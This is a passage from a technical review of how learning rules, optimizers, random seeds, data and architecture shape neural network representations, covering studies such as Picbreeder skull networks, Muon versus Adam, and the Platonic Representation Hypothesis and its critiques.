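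Removing the shared baseline cut the untrained network's advantage from 0.030 to 0.005. Of 28 versions of the analysis, 5 clearly favoured the untrained network, 9 clearly favoured backpropagation and 14 were inconclusive. Leutenegger then repeated the work on scans of eight other people. With the standard processing for those scans, no analysis favoured the untrained network. Leaving the baseline in put the untrained network ahead in all eight people, as Leutenegger had predicted before looking at the unprocessed data. The series deserves some credit because Leutenegger published the corrections prominently and reported that 24 of the final study's 88 advance predictions failed.

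Some results still hold under ridge regression, which is unaffected by a constant baseline. Networks trained with backpropagation predicted V1 better than the untrained network in both sets of scans. In the original scans, they also predicted it better than networks trained with the other three rules, in every training run. But a simple map of each picture's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of the networks. Backpropagation also had by far the highest accuracy, so its lead may come from having learned more.

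The other surviving result is that the network trained by backpropagation resembles the lateral occipital complex, an area that responds to objects, more than the untrained network does. Leutenegger found no significant differences among the four rules in this area, but this is weak support for the claim. All four scored between 0.004 and 0.008, and the three people's scans agreed with one another at only 0.018, so the data are noisy enough that they could easily hide a large effect of the learning rule.

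### Telling rules apart by what they change

Comparing trained networks with a brain may be a poor way to detect a learning rule. Liu and colleagues point out that several rules could produce similar activity by the end of training, so recordings made only afterwards may not reveal which rule produced it. Portes, Schmid and Murray, in *Distinguishing Learning Rules with Brain Machine Interfaces* (2022), proposed looking at how activity changes during learning.

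In a brain–machine interface, an animal moves a cursor with its neural activity alone, and the experimenter decides how each neuron affects the cursor. When the experimenter changes this mapping, the animal cannot know the new one at first. If its brain assigns credit using an internal estimate of each neuron's effect, that estimate will be wrong in a predictable way.

In the earlier example, two hidden neurons each have an activity of 1, the output is 2*h*₁ − *h*₂ = 1, and the desired output is 3. If the weights 2 and −1 belong to the interface, only the activities can change. A rule that uses these weights moves the activities in the direction (2, −1) and reaches the target at (1.8, 0.6). A rule based on the wrong assumption that both neurons raise the output equally moves them in the direction (1, 1) and reaches the target at (3, 3). Both solutions give an output of exactly 3, with the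 same starting point, data and objective. Someone who knows the starting point and the interface can tell the rules apart by the change in activity.

Portes and colleagues tested this idea in simulated recurrent networks. They trained each network to move a cursor, changed the mapping, and had the network relearn the task with one of two learning rules. The first was a supervised rule, closely related to e-prop, that used an imperfect estimate of the mapping. The second was node perturbation, which uses noise and reward instead of an estimate. Both rules were designed to reduce the same squared error. For each network, the researchers worked out how its activity tended to move from one moment to the next, before and after relearning, and checked which rule better predicted the change.

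The method usually identified the right rule, even when Portes and colleagues had to infer the network's internal estimate from its activity. It failed when that estimate was nearly correct, or became so during learning, because the two rules then predicted almost the same change. Strong feedback from the cursor made networks trained by node perturbation hard to identify, because the feedback dominated their activity. Supervised networks were hard to identify when noise was confined to very few dimensions. An experiment on real animals might need recordings from many neurons over long periods, and it would have to account for other kinds of learning happening at the same time.

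Related work on image networks supports the same conclusion. Portes and colleagues report that Nayebi and colleagues (2020) found that a classifier could identify the optimizer and settings used to train a network from its weights and activity. The classifier needed labelled examples of each case, which nobody has for a brain.

These simulations complicate the idea that different learning rules reach the same end result by different routes. Portes and colleagues compared activity before and after relearning, so the rules had also left the networks with different final dynamics. That is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that their trained networks were nearly equally distant from the monkeys. A rule's effect is easier to see when the starting point is known. Differences between the starting points of a network and an animal can hide the effect, and a single score for overall similarity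 may miss it anyway.

Whether the remaining difference matters depends on what else uses the representation. In the two-neuron example, (1.8, 0.6) and (3, 3) move the cursor equally well, but another part of the system that acted on the sum of the two activities would receive 2.4 in the first case and 6 in the second. The experiments described here compared activity, mostly on a single trained task or a set of pictures. None measured what the networks would choose in situations where training had not determined the choice, which is where any difference in values would have to appear.

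## Experiments that change the optimizer or the search method

An experimenter can also keep backpropagation and change only the optimizer. Engineers do this routinely, so optimizer comparisons cover far larger networks than comparisons with biologically plausible rules. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the optimizer affects what kind of solution a network reaches as well as how fast. They think researchers' focus on speed comes from picturing training as a descent into a single valley, where every method ends at the same lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and different optimizers may end in different ones.

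### Optimizers that forget less or use fewer weights

Pascanu and colleagues' first example concerns forgetting. SGD and AdamW, a version of Adam, adjust each weight without accounting for simultaneous changes to the others. Suppose the output is *w*₁ + *w*₂ and is too low by 1. Raising either weight by 1 would correct this, but raising both by 1 would make the output too high by 1. A method that accounts for the interaction would raise each weight by a half. The optimizer Shampoo approximates such a method. Pascanu and colleagues reasoned that overshooting disturbs features the network already uses, so a network trained with Shampoo should forget less.

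They tested this on small networks with one hidden layer, which learned three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels rearranged differently. In each of ten runs, all three optimizers started from the same weights. They tuned each optimizer separately and used test error to decide when to stop training on each version. At the end, the Shampoo networks had the highest average accuracy across the three versions, and their hidden activity occupied fewer dimensions.

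In a second test, the networks saw the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on. Networks trained with Adam ended up accurate only on the last pair, even with a lower learning rate, while those trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

Pascanu and colleagues describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. The setting also gives the optimizer unusual freedom, because once training moves on to new digits, no data constrain the network's answers on the old ones. The gap between optimizers might be much smaller if the networks were trained on all ten digits together.

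Their other example is an optimizer designed to produce sparse solutions, in which most weights are close to zero. It multiplies each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's size, so small weights hardly move. Suppose training starts from (1, 0.01) in the earlier example with the input (1, 2) and the target 5. Ordinary gradient descent fits the training case perfectly with weights of about (1.80, 1.60). If the optimizer multiplies each gradient by the size of the weight and takes small steps, it also fits the case perfectly, but with weights of about (4.58, 0.21), so the first weight produces more than 90% of the output.

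Rewriting the model so that each weight is a power of some other number can produce the same effect, which is how the idea began. Pascanu and colleagues accept that what an optimizer achieves can often be built into the architecture instead. This makes the effects of optimizers and architectures harder to separate, but it doesn't support the view that data and objective alone determine what a network represents and values.

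### One skull, two networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) compared two much less similar ways of finding a network. The first was Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network produced each picture by computing each pixel's colour from its coordinates and its distance from the centre. A visitor saw 15 pictures and picked favourites, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT mutated and recombined their networks to make the next 15. NEAT starts with very small networks and occasionally adds neurons and connections. Visitors could publish their pictures for others to continue from, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

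Kumar and colleagues then trained a second network to draw the same skull. They first converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one that computes the same function, because SGD got stuck in all three attempts to train the original, irregularly wired network. They then gave the layered network new random weights and trained it for 100,000 steps to match the colour of every pixel, which produced a picture that looks identical to the evolved network's.

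A picture-drawing network has so few possible inputs that we can inspect its response to all of them. Each hidden neuron responds to every pixel, and we can display those responses as a picture. In the evolved network, left–right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the SGD network, the hidden neurons' pictures are irregular patchworks, and the two sides of the skull match only at the output.

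The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. Changing some weights in the evolved network opened the skull's mouth or made it wink, whereas changing a weight in the SGD network just distorted the skull. They found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. Changing one weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem from side to side, whereas changing a weight in its SGD counterpart often altered the stem, body and colour together.

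Kumar and colleagues call the SGD network's organization a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network encode a regularity that could be encoded once, such as the symmetry of the skull. It is entangled because changing one feature also changes others that should be independent. They call the opposite a unified factored representation, in which the network encodes each regularity once and keeps independent features separate.

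A rotation of the hidden activity can hide its structure, so they also plotted the activity along its main directions of variation and moved the weights in random directions. The SGD networks still looked disorganized, as did networks with ordinary ReLU neurons. The difference therefore probably doesn't come from looking at single neurons.

Braun and colleagues had shown that networks with the same outputs can differ this much internally, and the two skull networks show that practical search methods can produce such a difference. The comparison is weaker evidence about learning rules, because the evolved network never had the skull as its target. People selected whichever images interested them, found symmetry early on, and reached something like a face before they reached a skull. The objective, the order of learning and the growth of the architecture therefore differed along with the search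 method.

Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Woolley and Stanley (2011) that separates some of these factors. When NEAT had to reproduce Picbreeder images as explicit targets, it produced networks with significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. This suggests that having a fixed target may matter more than whether the search uses gradients, which would support the view that the objective determines representations.

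The detailed comparison covers only three images and relies heavily on visual judgement, although Kumar and colleagues published every weight sweep. They also suggest that large language models may have fractured representations. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three attempts, but failed all three times with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. They acknowledge that GPT-4 may have learned either a single procedure for adding or enough separate ones to cover the cases.

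### Wiring, depth and optimizer

The two skull networks also differed in their wiring. The evolved network used few of the possible connections between layers, while the SGD network could use all of them. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved wiring, replaced the other weights with random ones, and trained the network with Adam. Its hidden pictures became partly organized, with a strong tendency towards symmetry. So some of the fracture in the original comparison came from the architecture.

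Do and colleagues then looked for good wiring without copying it from evolution. They trained a fully connected network, removed neurons that behaved much like others in the same layer, and retrained what was left. Repeating this cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left cleaner, more symmetrical hidden pictures. Three standard pruning methods did not produce this structure, so having fewer weights isn't enough. The structure also depended on depth, appearing in a skull network with 12 layers but not with 11 or 13.

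The optimizer comparison used Muon, which treats the gradient for each layer as a matrix and evens out its strength in different directions. If the gradient is a hundred times stronger in one direction than in another, Muon still moves the weights about equally far in both. Pruned networks trained with Muon were better organized than those trained with Adam, but they also reached a lower training loss, so they may simply have been better organized because they fitted the picture better. In a simpler task that involved combining stripes, SGD, Adam and Muon all did best at the same width and depth. Muon produced organized solutions most often there, and Adam least often.

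These scores call for some caution. Do and colleagues changed one weight at a time and used a vision-language model to judge the resulting picture. According to the main text, a weight passes if the picture still shows the same object, but in the appendix's prompt they ask the model whether the picture has changed meaningfully, which is nearly the opposite question. The plots of hidden activity are more convincing than the scores.

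Training one network to draw the skull, butterfly and apple removed all the organized structure. This is only weak evidence against the idea that more data will repair fractured representations, because the three pictures have little in common. Kumar and colleagues had imagined training on many skulls, for which a shared rule about symmetry would be useful.

### How much changes with the random seed alone

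The baseline for all these comparisons is the variation between random seeds. McCoy, Min and Linzen (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019) fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, using the same data and changing only the random seed. On ordinary test sentences, every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

Accuracy varied from 0% to 66.2% across runs on cases designed to expose a shortcut, in which two sentences contain the same words but the first does not imply the second. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor." Someone who trained only one network with each of two optimizers could easily have gotten two runs with very different accuracy and attributed the whole difference to the optimizer.

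Later studies found similar variation in fine-tuning. *All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) cites work by Zhong and colleagues in which changing the fine-tuning seed changed about 8% of a model's answers on the same sentence task. It also cites Sellam and colleagues, who changed the pretraining seed and found larger gaps on unfamiliar kinds of data. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025), the standard deviation of accuracy across five seeds reached about 4.3 percentage points on one language task (a variance of 18.22).

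Pretraining itself seems more stable. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers 50 pretraining runs of models with 14 million to 410 million parameters and reports that training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers. Two of the outliers were 410-million-parameter models whose loss spiked during training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found that these two models' predictions ended up much further from those of the other seeds.

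Increasing model size also helps language models trained with different random seeds converge. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared such models' predictions throughout training. The predictions first became more alike, then moved sharply apart, and then, except in the smaller models, slowly came together again. Larger models did so faster. Agreement was better for common and grammatical words than for rare words and those that carry most of the content. This supports the view that scale reduces arbitrary differences, but less so for uncommon content, where the data constrain a model least.

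### Large models and broad data

Even if all the results from small networks hold, the choice of optimizer may make little difference to a large model trained on varied text. The best evidence for this is in *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026). They trained language models with 124 million, 0.7 billion and 4.5 billion parameters, using six optimizers that included Adam and Muon. At each size, they used the same starting weights and the same web text in the same order for every optimizer, but tuned the learning rate separately for each.

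The optimizers reached different losses, but the gap between any two was nearly constant across all the test text. After 10,000 steps, the small Muon model's loss was about 0.07 below the Adam model's on both easy and hard passages. Zhang and colleagues measured this with an agreement score that equals 1 when two models' losses differ only by a constant, and they counted anything above 0.95 as close agreement. They repeated the main experiments with ten random seeds.

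| What differed between the models | Was the gap nearly constant? |
|---|---|
| Optimizer | Yes, after about 2,000 steps |
| Optimizer and random starting weights | Yes, after about 2,000 steps |
| Optimizer and type of attention or activation function | Yes |
| Hidden layers of width 768 and 384 | Yes |
| Hidden layers of width 768 and 64 | No |
| Training on two similar collections of web text | Partly, then less so as training continued |
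| Training on web text and on scientific papers or code | No, even with the same optimizer |

Changing the optimizer made a model slightly better or worse at everything, whereas changing the data changed what it was relatively good at. This is close to what the moderate form of the claim predicts. However, all six optimizers relied on backpropagation, so the result provides little evidence about how much the method of credit assignment matters.

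The measurement could also miss differences that matter for values. Zhang and colleagues averaged the loss over batches of text, which can hide disagreements about rare tokens. The loss also depends only on the probability of the token that came next, so two models that both give it 0.5 have the same loss even if they spread the other half over quite different alternatives. Agreement was weaker on scientific papers and code when the models had trained only on web text, and it did not clearly appear on random tokens.

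The models' hidden states grew less alike during training, and Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that models trained with different optimizers learn different features. That may be right, but they used cosine similarity, which, unlike CKA, depends on how the neurons are numbered because it compares hidden states neuron by neuron. The result does rule out the simplest explanation for the steady gap in losses, which is that all the optimizers lead to nearly the same weights.

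Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), an overlapping team, report larger differences between optimizers in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*. They gave each optimizer the same data and training budget, then tested the models on distorted photographs and misspelt text. Muon did best on average for all four models (two image networks and two language models of 124 million and 354 million parameters). The language models trained with Muon also did better after further training on instructions, although both sets of models used Adam for that stage.

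These comparisons match the training budget but not the final loss, and Muon learns faster, so its models may just have learned more. The steady gap that Zhang and colleagues found could arise this way, because a loss 0.07 lower on all text, misspelt or not, lowers perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by about 7% without any special resistance to misspelling. Ruan and colleagues did prove that Muon separates the classes by a wider margin than Adam at equal loss in a simplified one-layer classifier, but the experiments do not show that this explains the results in the larger models.

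Their clearest evidence on representations is the effective rank, which measures how many directions the hidden activity uses. It is 2 if the activity splits evenly between two directions and close to 1 if one direction dominates. Averaged over layers, it was 16.0 for Muon and 11.1 for Adam in the smaller language model. In an image transformer it was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. But effective rank depends on how strongly a network represents each feature, so these numbers do not show that the networks represent different things.

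It is also unclear whether a higher or lower effective rank is better. Muon and Shampoo both use the matrix structure of the weights, yet Shampoo lowered the effective rank in Pascanu and colleagues' experiment. They presented this as an advantage because it leaves room for later tasks, while Ruan and colleagues favor a higher rank because it gives later tasks more to draw on. Both could be right for their own tasks. The optimizer's effect evidently depends on the network and the data.

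### Differences that appear when training continues

Two models with similar scores may still respond differently to further training if they were pretrained with different optimizers. This matters because developers shape a language model's conduct after pretraining. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, found that switching to Muon to fine-tune a model pretrained with Adam degraded its performance. Their evidence suggests that the switch disrupts what the model learned in pretraining, and that stronger updates disrupt it more. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, narrowed the gap between Muon and Adam. These experiments measured performance and did not test whether the choice of optimizer affects a model's values.

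Part of the difference may lie outside the network's weights. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients and their squares, and uses them to scale its next steps. In *Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation*, Takahashi, Hiwa and Hiroyasu (2026) gave small networks two training histories that left them equally good at reconstructing the same two signals, with similar internal representations (a CKA of about 0.93). All the networks favoured the first signal, and the researchers then gave them ten identical updates that favoured the second.

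| Training history | Error on the second signal | Error on the first signal |
|---|---|---|
| First signal always clearer | 0.81 → 0.57 | 0.40 → 0.59 |
| Errors on the first signal weighted more heavily | 0.82 → 0.70 | 0.40 → 0.48 |

The first group changed its priorities much faster. When Takahashi and colleagues reset Adam's running averages before the ten updates, the difference almost disappeared. When they swapped the averages of squared gradients between the two groups without changing the weights, the second group changed faster instead. By 500 updates, the two groups favoured the second signal to a similar degree.

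## Surveys of trained models: how far representations converge

Experiments that change one factor at a time take a lot of compute, so most of them cover few networks. Surveys instead compare the representations of models that other people have already trained with different architectures, data and objectives. If models trained in very different ways have similar representations, the learning rule may also make little difference. Surveys find some convergence, but the amount depends heavily on how similarity is measured.

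### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a good enough model of either would recover the same world behind them.

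Huh and colleagues measured the similarity between models by comparing nearest neighbours. For each of about 1,000 pictures, they found the ten others that one model represents most similarly, did the same for a second model, and counted how many appeared on both lists. A picture scores 0.3 if three of the ten match, and the score for the pair of models is the average over all the pictures. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01. The score depends only on the two lists for each picture. They chose this measure partly because CKA had shown only a very weak trend, and they argue that the exact distance a model places between dissimilar things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter.

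Their first survey covered 78 vision models. Models that did well on more of the 19 test tasks had representations more similar to each other than those of weaker models. The collection is less diverse than its size suggests. Sixty of the models were ResNets, a standard convolutional network, trained with contrastive objectives, which teach a network to represent two versions of the same picture similarly. These sixty differed mostly in their training images, some of which were synthetic. The trend may therefore arise partly because training on natural photographs made models both better at the tasks and more alike.

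The second survey compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and the language models their captions. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours agreed with those of the vision models. But the score reached only 0.16, so even the best-matched models shared fewer than two neighbours out of ten. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining disagreement is noise or a real difference. Some of it probably arises because the captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and longer captions did raise the score.

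### Why representations might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence. Each additional task rules out some representations, so fewer remain for models that can do many tasks. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. And networks tend to find simple solutions, a tendency that may grow stronger with size.

They also worked out an idealised case, in which a contrastive model learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together in time. At the minimum of its objective, the inner product of two representations equals, apart from a constant, the pointwise mutual information of the observations:

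log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) *P*(*b*))].

Suppose dogs appear in 10% of moments, leads in 10%, and both together in 4%. By chance they would coincide in only 1% of moments, so their pointwise mutual information is log 4, or about 1.4. If every event has exactly one picture and exactly one sentence, these probabilities are the same in both kinds of data, and a vision model and a language model should learn the same inner products. Real pictures and sentences do not match one to one. Huh and colleagues give the example "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to photograph.

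The learning rule does not appear in this derivation because the result concerns the minimum of the objective, not how training reaches it. Simon and colleagues cite similar results for the global optimum of several supervised and self-supervised objectives, given suitable data. These results give good theoretical support to the view that learning rules are interchangeable, as long as they reach the optimum. However, real networks stop short of it, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that two models can both come very close to the best possible loss and still have quite different representations.

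The three causes also have different implications for brains. Pressure from many tasks should affect any learner that masters them. A bias toward simple solutions, however, may depend on the learning rule. Huh and colleagues' evidence for this bias includes work by Gunasekar and colleagues, in which different optimizers reached different solutions. If convergence depends mostly on this bias, it may not extend to a system that learns differently.

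The hypothesis is also hard to reconcile with Betker's view that the dataset determines everything. If models trained on different datasets learn the same representation, the choice of dataset matters less than he suggests. The two views are compatible only if the datasets are all large, varied samples of the same world.

### What survives a correction for size

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that a network's size can inflate similarity scores in two ways. Wider networks have more neurons relative to the number of test pictures, which raises CKA even between unrelated representations. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare. There are 144 pairs between two 12-layer networks and 1,600 between two 40-layer networks, so the highest score is likely to be higher by chance alone. More capable models tend to be wider and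 deeper, so some of the apparent convergence could come from their size.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions among the pictures hundreds of times and repeated the calculation each time, including the choice of the best pair of layers. They then set the zero of the calibrated scale at the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. If this threshold is 0.4 and the unshuffled score is 0.55, the calibrated score is (0.55 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4) = 0.25.

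They then repeated the comparison for all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision models. The table shows how strongly each similarity measure correlated with the language model's capability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes distance (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared neighbours, nearest 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
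| Shared neighbours, nearest 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on local neighbourhoods but not on the overall arrangement of their inputs, which they call the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Some overall similarity remained, and all 204 pairs still scored above chance on both kinds of measure. Its growth with capability mostly disappeared, though a correlation of 0.45 suggests that some may remain. They also found that models agree on which inputs are close together but not on how close they are. A version of CKA that responds only to very short distances showed no agreement beyond chance for most pairs.

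*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) replied that this comparison had changed two things at once. It noted that neighbour overlap is local and depends only on which inputs are related, whereas CKA is global and depends on how strongly they are related. The paper therefore introduced a global measure that ignores distances. The measure uses the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all the points, directly or indirectly. For 1,024 pictures the tree has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that two models have in common. After the same calibration, this score also rose with capability, and its rank correlation with neighbour overlap across the 204 pairs was 0.968.

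You and colleagues then also required distances to agree. They weighted each shared link by exp(−|log *d*₁ − log *d*₂| / τ), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the link's rescaled lengths in the two models. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. The last two columns give the average calibrated score as a percentage of its value without this requirement.

| τ | Weight of a link if its lengths differ by 10% | Shared neighbours | Shared tree links |
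|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | less than 0.0001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

You and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter test is bound to lower the scores. More tellingly, the scores on both measures also rose less with capability as the test became stricter. In their view, more capable models increasingly agree about which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less about the distances between them.

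The correlation of 0.968 overstates the evidence for global agreement. Barring ties, a minimum spanning tree always links each point to its nearest neighbour, and a single link can be the nearest-neighbour link for at most two points. At least half the links therefore join nearest neighbours, pairs that local measures also count. You et al. accept that individual links can be short, but call the tree global because it must connect all the points. They also used the same pictures and largely the same models as Gröger et al., so their study is more a reanalysis than an independent replication.

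Global convergence is still an open question. *From Plato to Aristotle* argues that calibrating the highest score over all layers can itself remove a global trend. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can judge the hypothesis until its supporters specify what counts as the same representation, and for which inputs. That seems right, because almost any two models match if any linear transformation is allowed and there are few inputs, while models of different widths can hardly be expected to agree on exact distances. Neighbour overlap is a reasonable compromise, but it could easily miss a weakly represented feature that controls an important decision.

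*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) identifies, for each word, the direction in a language model's hidden activity that most increases its tendency to produce that word, and does the same for the classes in image classifiers. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, roughly maps one model's directions onto another's, including those for words left out of the fitting. When the researchers used a rotation to carry a word's direction into an image generator, the object in the generated picture changed. This partly answers the objection that similar activity may have different effects. However, the study concerns how models name things, and two systems that name harm in the same way may still differ in whether they avoid it.

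In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) object on philosophical grounds to inferring that models represent reality because their representations align. If a dog and a badly lit horse both produce the same internal state, correlation alone does not determine whether the state represents "dog" or "dog or horse in bad light". They draw on theories that determine what a state represents by what it does for the rest of the system. They consider the evidence compatible with the more modest claim that models trained on large datasets develop similar, useful structures. This claim is enough for the question about learning rules, which does not depend on whether the shared structure matches reality.

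### Which ingredient drives convergence?

Two surveys of vision models were designed to separate the effects of objective, data and architecture. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared 64 models on 23 collections of images, using linear CKA to measure similarity. It tested whether pairs of models that are relatively similar on one collection, such as photographs of flowers, are also relatively similar on another, such as medical images. The correlation of these similarities between collections averaged 0.756, so the pairs mostly kept their ranking, with clear exceptions.

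The objective had the largest effect on this consistency. Similarities among self-supervised models, which learn from images without labels, carried over best, and similarities between models trained on labelled images and models trained on images with captions carried over worst. Model size had some effect and architecture had little. But the objective was closely tied to the data, since only the models trained with captions had used the largest datasets, and all the models trained on ImageNet-21K, a large image collection, had learned from its labels. The amount of data seemed to matter little among models trained on large, varied collections, although training on less diverse data changed the results.

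Self-supervised models had the most consistent similarities, but models trained with captions were the most similar to one another, so consistency is also different from convergence. On ImageNet, many pairs of accurate models had low similarity, which counts against the idea that all strong models are alike, at least when similarity is measured with CKA.

Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, examined which features models share. They showed 162 models 22,248 pictures of objects and split each model's pattern of similarities between the pictures into 50 dimensions, or 8,100 in all. One dimension might be high for animals, another for red things. They then matched the dimensions between models and gave each a universality score, which is near 1 if the dimension recurs in all the other models and near 0 if the matches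 are no better than chance.

The scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54, while repeated analyses of the same model typically agreed at 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions were far from universal. When people labelled a sample of the dimensions, they judged 80% of the highly universal ones to be at least partly about the meaning of the objects, and could not interpret 78% of the least universal ones. But the shared dimensions contributed about as much to a model's overall pattern of similarities as the idiosyncratic ones. Models can therefore share recognisable concepts and still organise much of their activity differently.

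Mahner and colleagues next averaged the scores for each model and compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect. In the table, ω² estimates the share of the variation between models that a factor explains, *g* is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations, and the *p*-values are corrected for multiple tests.

| What differed | Models compared | Effect | *p* |
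|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 trained to classify ImageNet-1K | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Type of task | 23 ResNet-50s trained on the same images | ω² = 0.60 | < 0.001 |
| Contrastive or other self-supervised objective | 10 ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet | *g* = 1.76 | 0.065 |
| Objective using images, captions or both | 9 transformers trained on the same collection | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet-1K or ImageNet-21K | 12 with matched architectures | *g* = −0.18 | > 0.99 |

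The second row comes from the cleanest comparison, which used networks with the same architecture and training images, each trained on a different visual task. There were 25 networks, but Mahner and colleagues left out two because each was the only one of its type. Tasks that involved recognising objects or scenes gave the most universal dimensions, followed by three-dimensional, geometric and then two-dimensional tasks. Object classification ranked highest and removing noise from images ranked lowest. All the groups scored low, however, with averages between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set of models. Mahner and colleagues attribute the low scores to the networks' narrow training.

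They conclude that no single factor, whether architecture, objective or data, accounts for universality across the whole set. That describes their results fairly, but it doesn't mean that each factor is unimportant. The groups were small, and one estimated effect was large (1.76 standard deviations), though ten models were too few to establish it. Only the objective had a clear effect, in the comparison that best controlled the other factors.

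The evidence on data is more limited. ImageNet-1K and ImageNet-21K are both labelled photographs from the same project, so switching between them changes relatively little. In another comparison, seven models with the same architecture and objective but different web datasets had unusually similar universality scores, although two models can have the same average score without sharing the same dimensions. These results suggest that one large collection of photographs can often replace another, but they don't show that the contents of the data are irrelevant.

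Architecture may matter more in language models. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's architectural family predicted similarity better than its developer or the source of its data, but the study acknowledges that its sample of four models is too small to separate these factors. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which covers models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, reports that untrained models were more alike than trained ones. Much of the similarity between language models may therefore come from their shared design. That explanation works less well for the agreement between vision and language models, because an untrained network processing a picture and another processing its caption would be unlikely to produce the same nearest neighbours.

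### The ingredient that hardly varied

None of these surveys compares learning rules. Nearly all the models learned by backpropagation, with optimizers from the same small family, such as SGD with momentum and versions of Adam. Huh and colleagues list their vision models by architecture, training task and data, but do not give the optimizers. Mahner and colleagues' controlled comparisons vary architecture, objective and data, but not the learning rule. The convergence therefore shows that representations can be fairly robust to changes in architecture and in large, varied datasets, but not whether they are robust to a change of learning rule, because the learning rule hardly varied.

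Backpropagation could itself cause some of the convergence. If it favours certain solutions, models trained with it may resemble each other whatever their data have in common. The surveys cannot distinguish this from convergence driven by the structure of the world, since either would make the models alike. Shuffling the pairs of pictures and captions removes the agreement between vision and language models, which shows that the data contribute to it. But the learning rule might still influence which of the regularities shared by pictures and captions the models learn.

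The models in a survey are also a selective sample. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to build systems that reason like people, and that a design may succeed because it suits the available hardware. Both tendencies would make successful models more alike than they have to be. Backpropagation runs efficiently on current hardware, which may help explain why there are almost no large models trained by other rules to survey.

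The way a model learns may affect what it has in common with other models. *From Plato to Aristotle* reports that the training procedure and the objective determine which kinds of similarity appear reliably across independently trained models. A training procedure includes more than a learning rule, so this does not establish whether the learning rule itself has an effect.

A better test could build on the 25 matched networks. An experimenter could keep the architecture, images and task fixed, train several networks with each of several learning rules, and check whether networks trained with different rules share fewer dimensions than networks that differ only in their random seed. Some of the rules would have to depart substantially from the gradient, such as feedback alignment or node perturbation. The networks would also need to reach similar accuracy, since the more capable models in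 Huh and colleagues' surveys were more alike. A mismatch in accuracy may matter less for Mahner and colleagues' measure, however, because they found no reliable link between a model's universality and its ImageNet accuracy.

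## Comparisons with brains, which learn by a different rule

Nearly all the surveyed models had learned by backpropagation, so the surveys could not show whether it causes some of the convergence among networks. Comparing networks with brains avoids this problem if brains learn by a different rule. If a brain still represents pictures much as a network does, a shared rule cannot explain the resemblance, and data and objective become more likely explanations.

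The strength of this argument depends on how much the brain's learning rule differs from the one used to train networks. *The brain as a blueprint* (2025), a survey of brain-inspired learning, says researchers have yet to establish this. If the cortex roughly follows the gradient, a resemblance between brains and networks would show only that gradient-following rules lead to similar representations, not that all effective rules do.

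A resemblance between brains and networks supports the claim about data and objectives, but a difference hardly counts against it, because the two differ in many ways besides their learning rules.

### How a network predicts a brain scan

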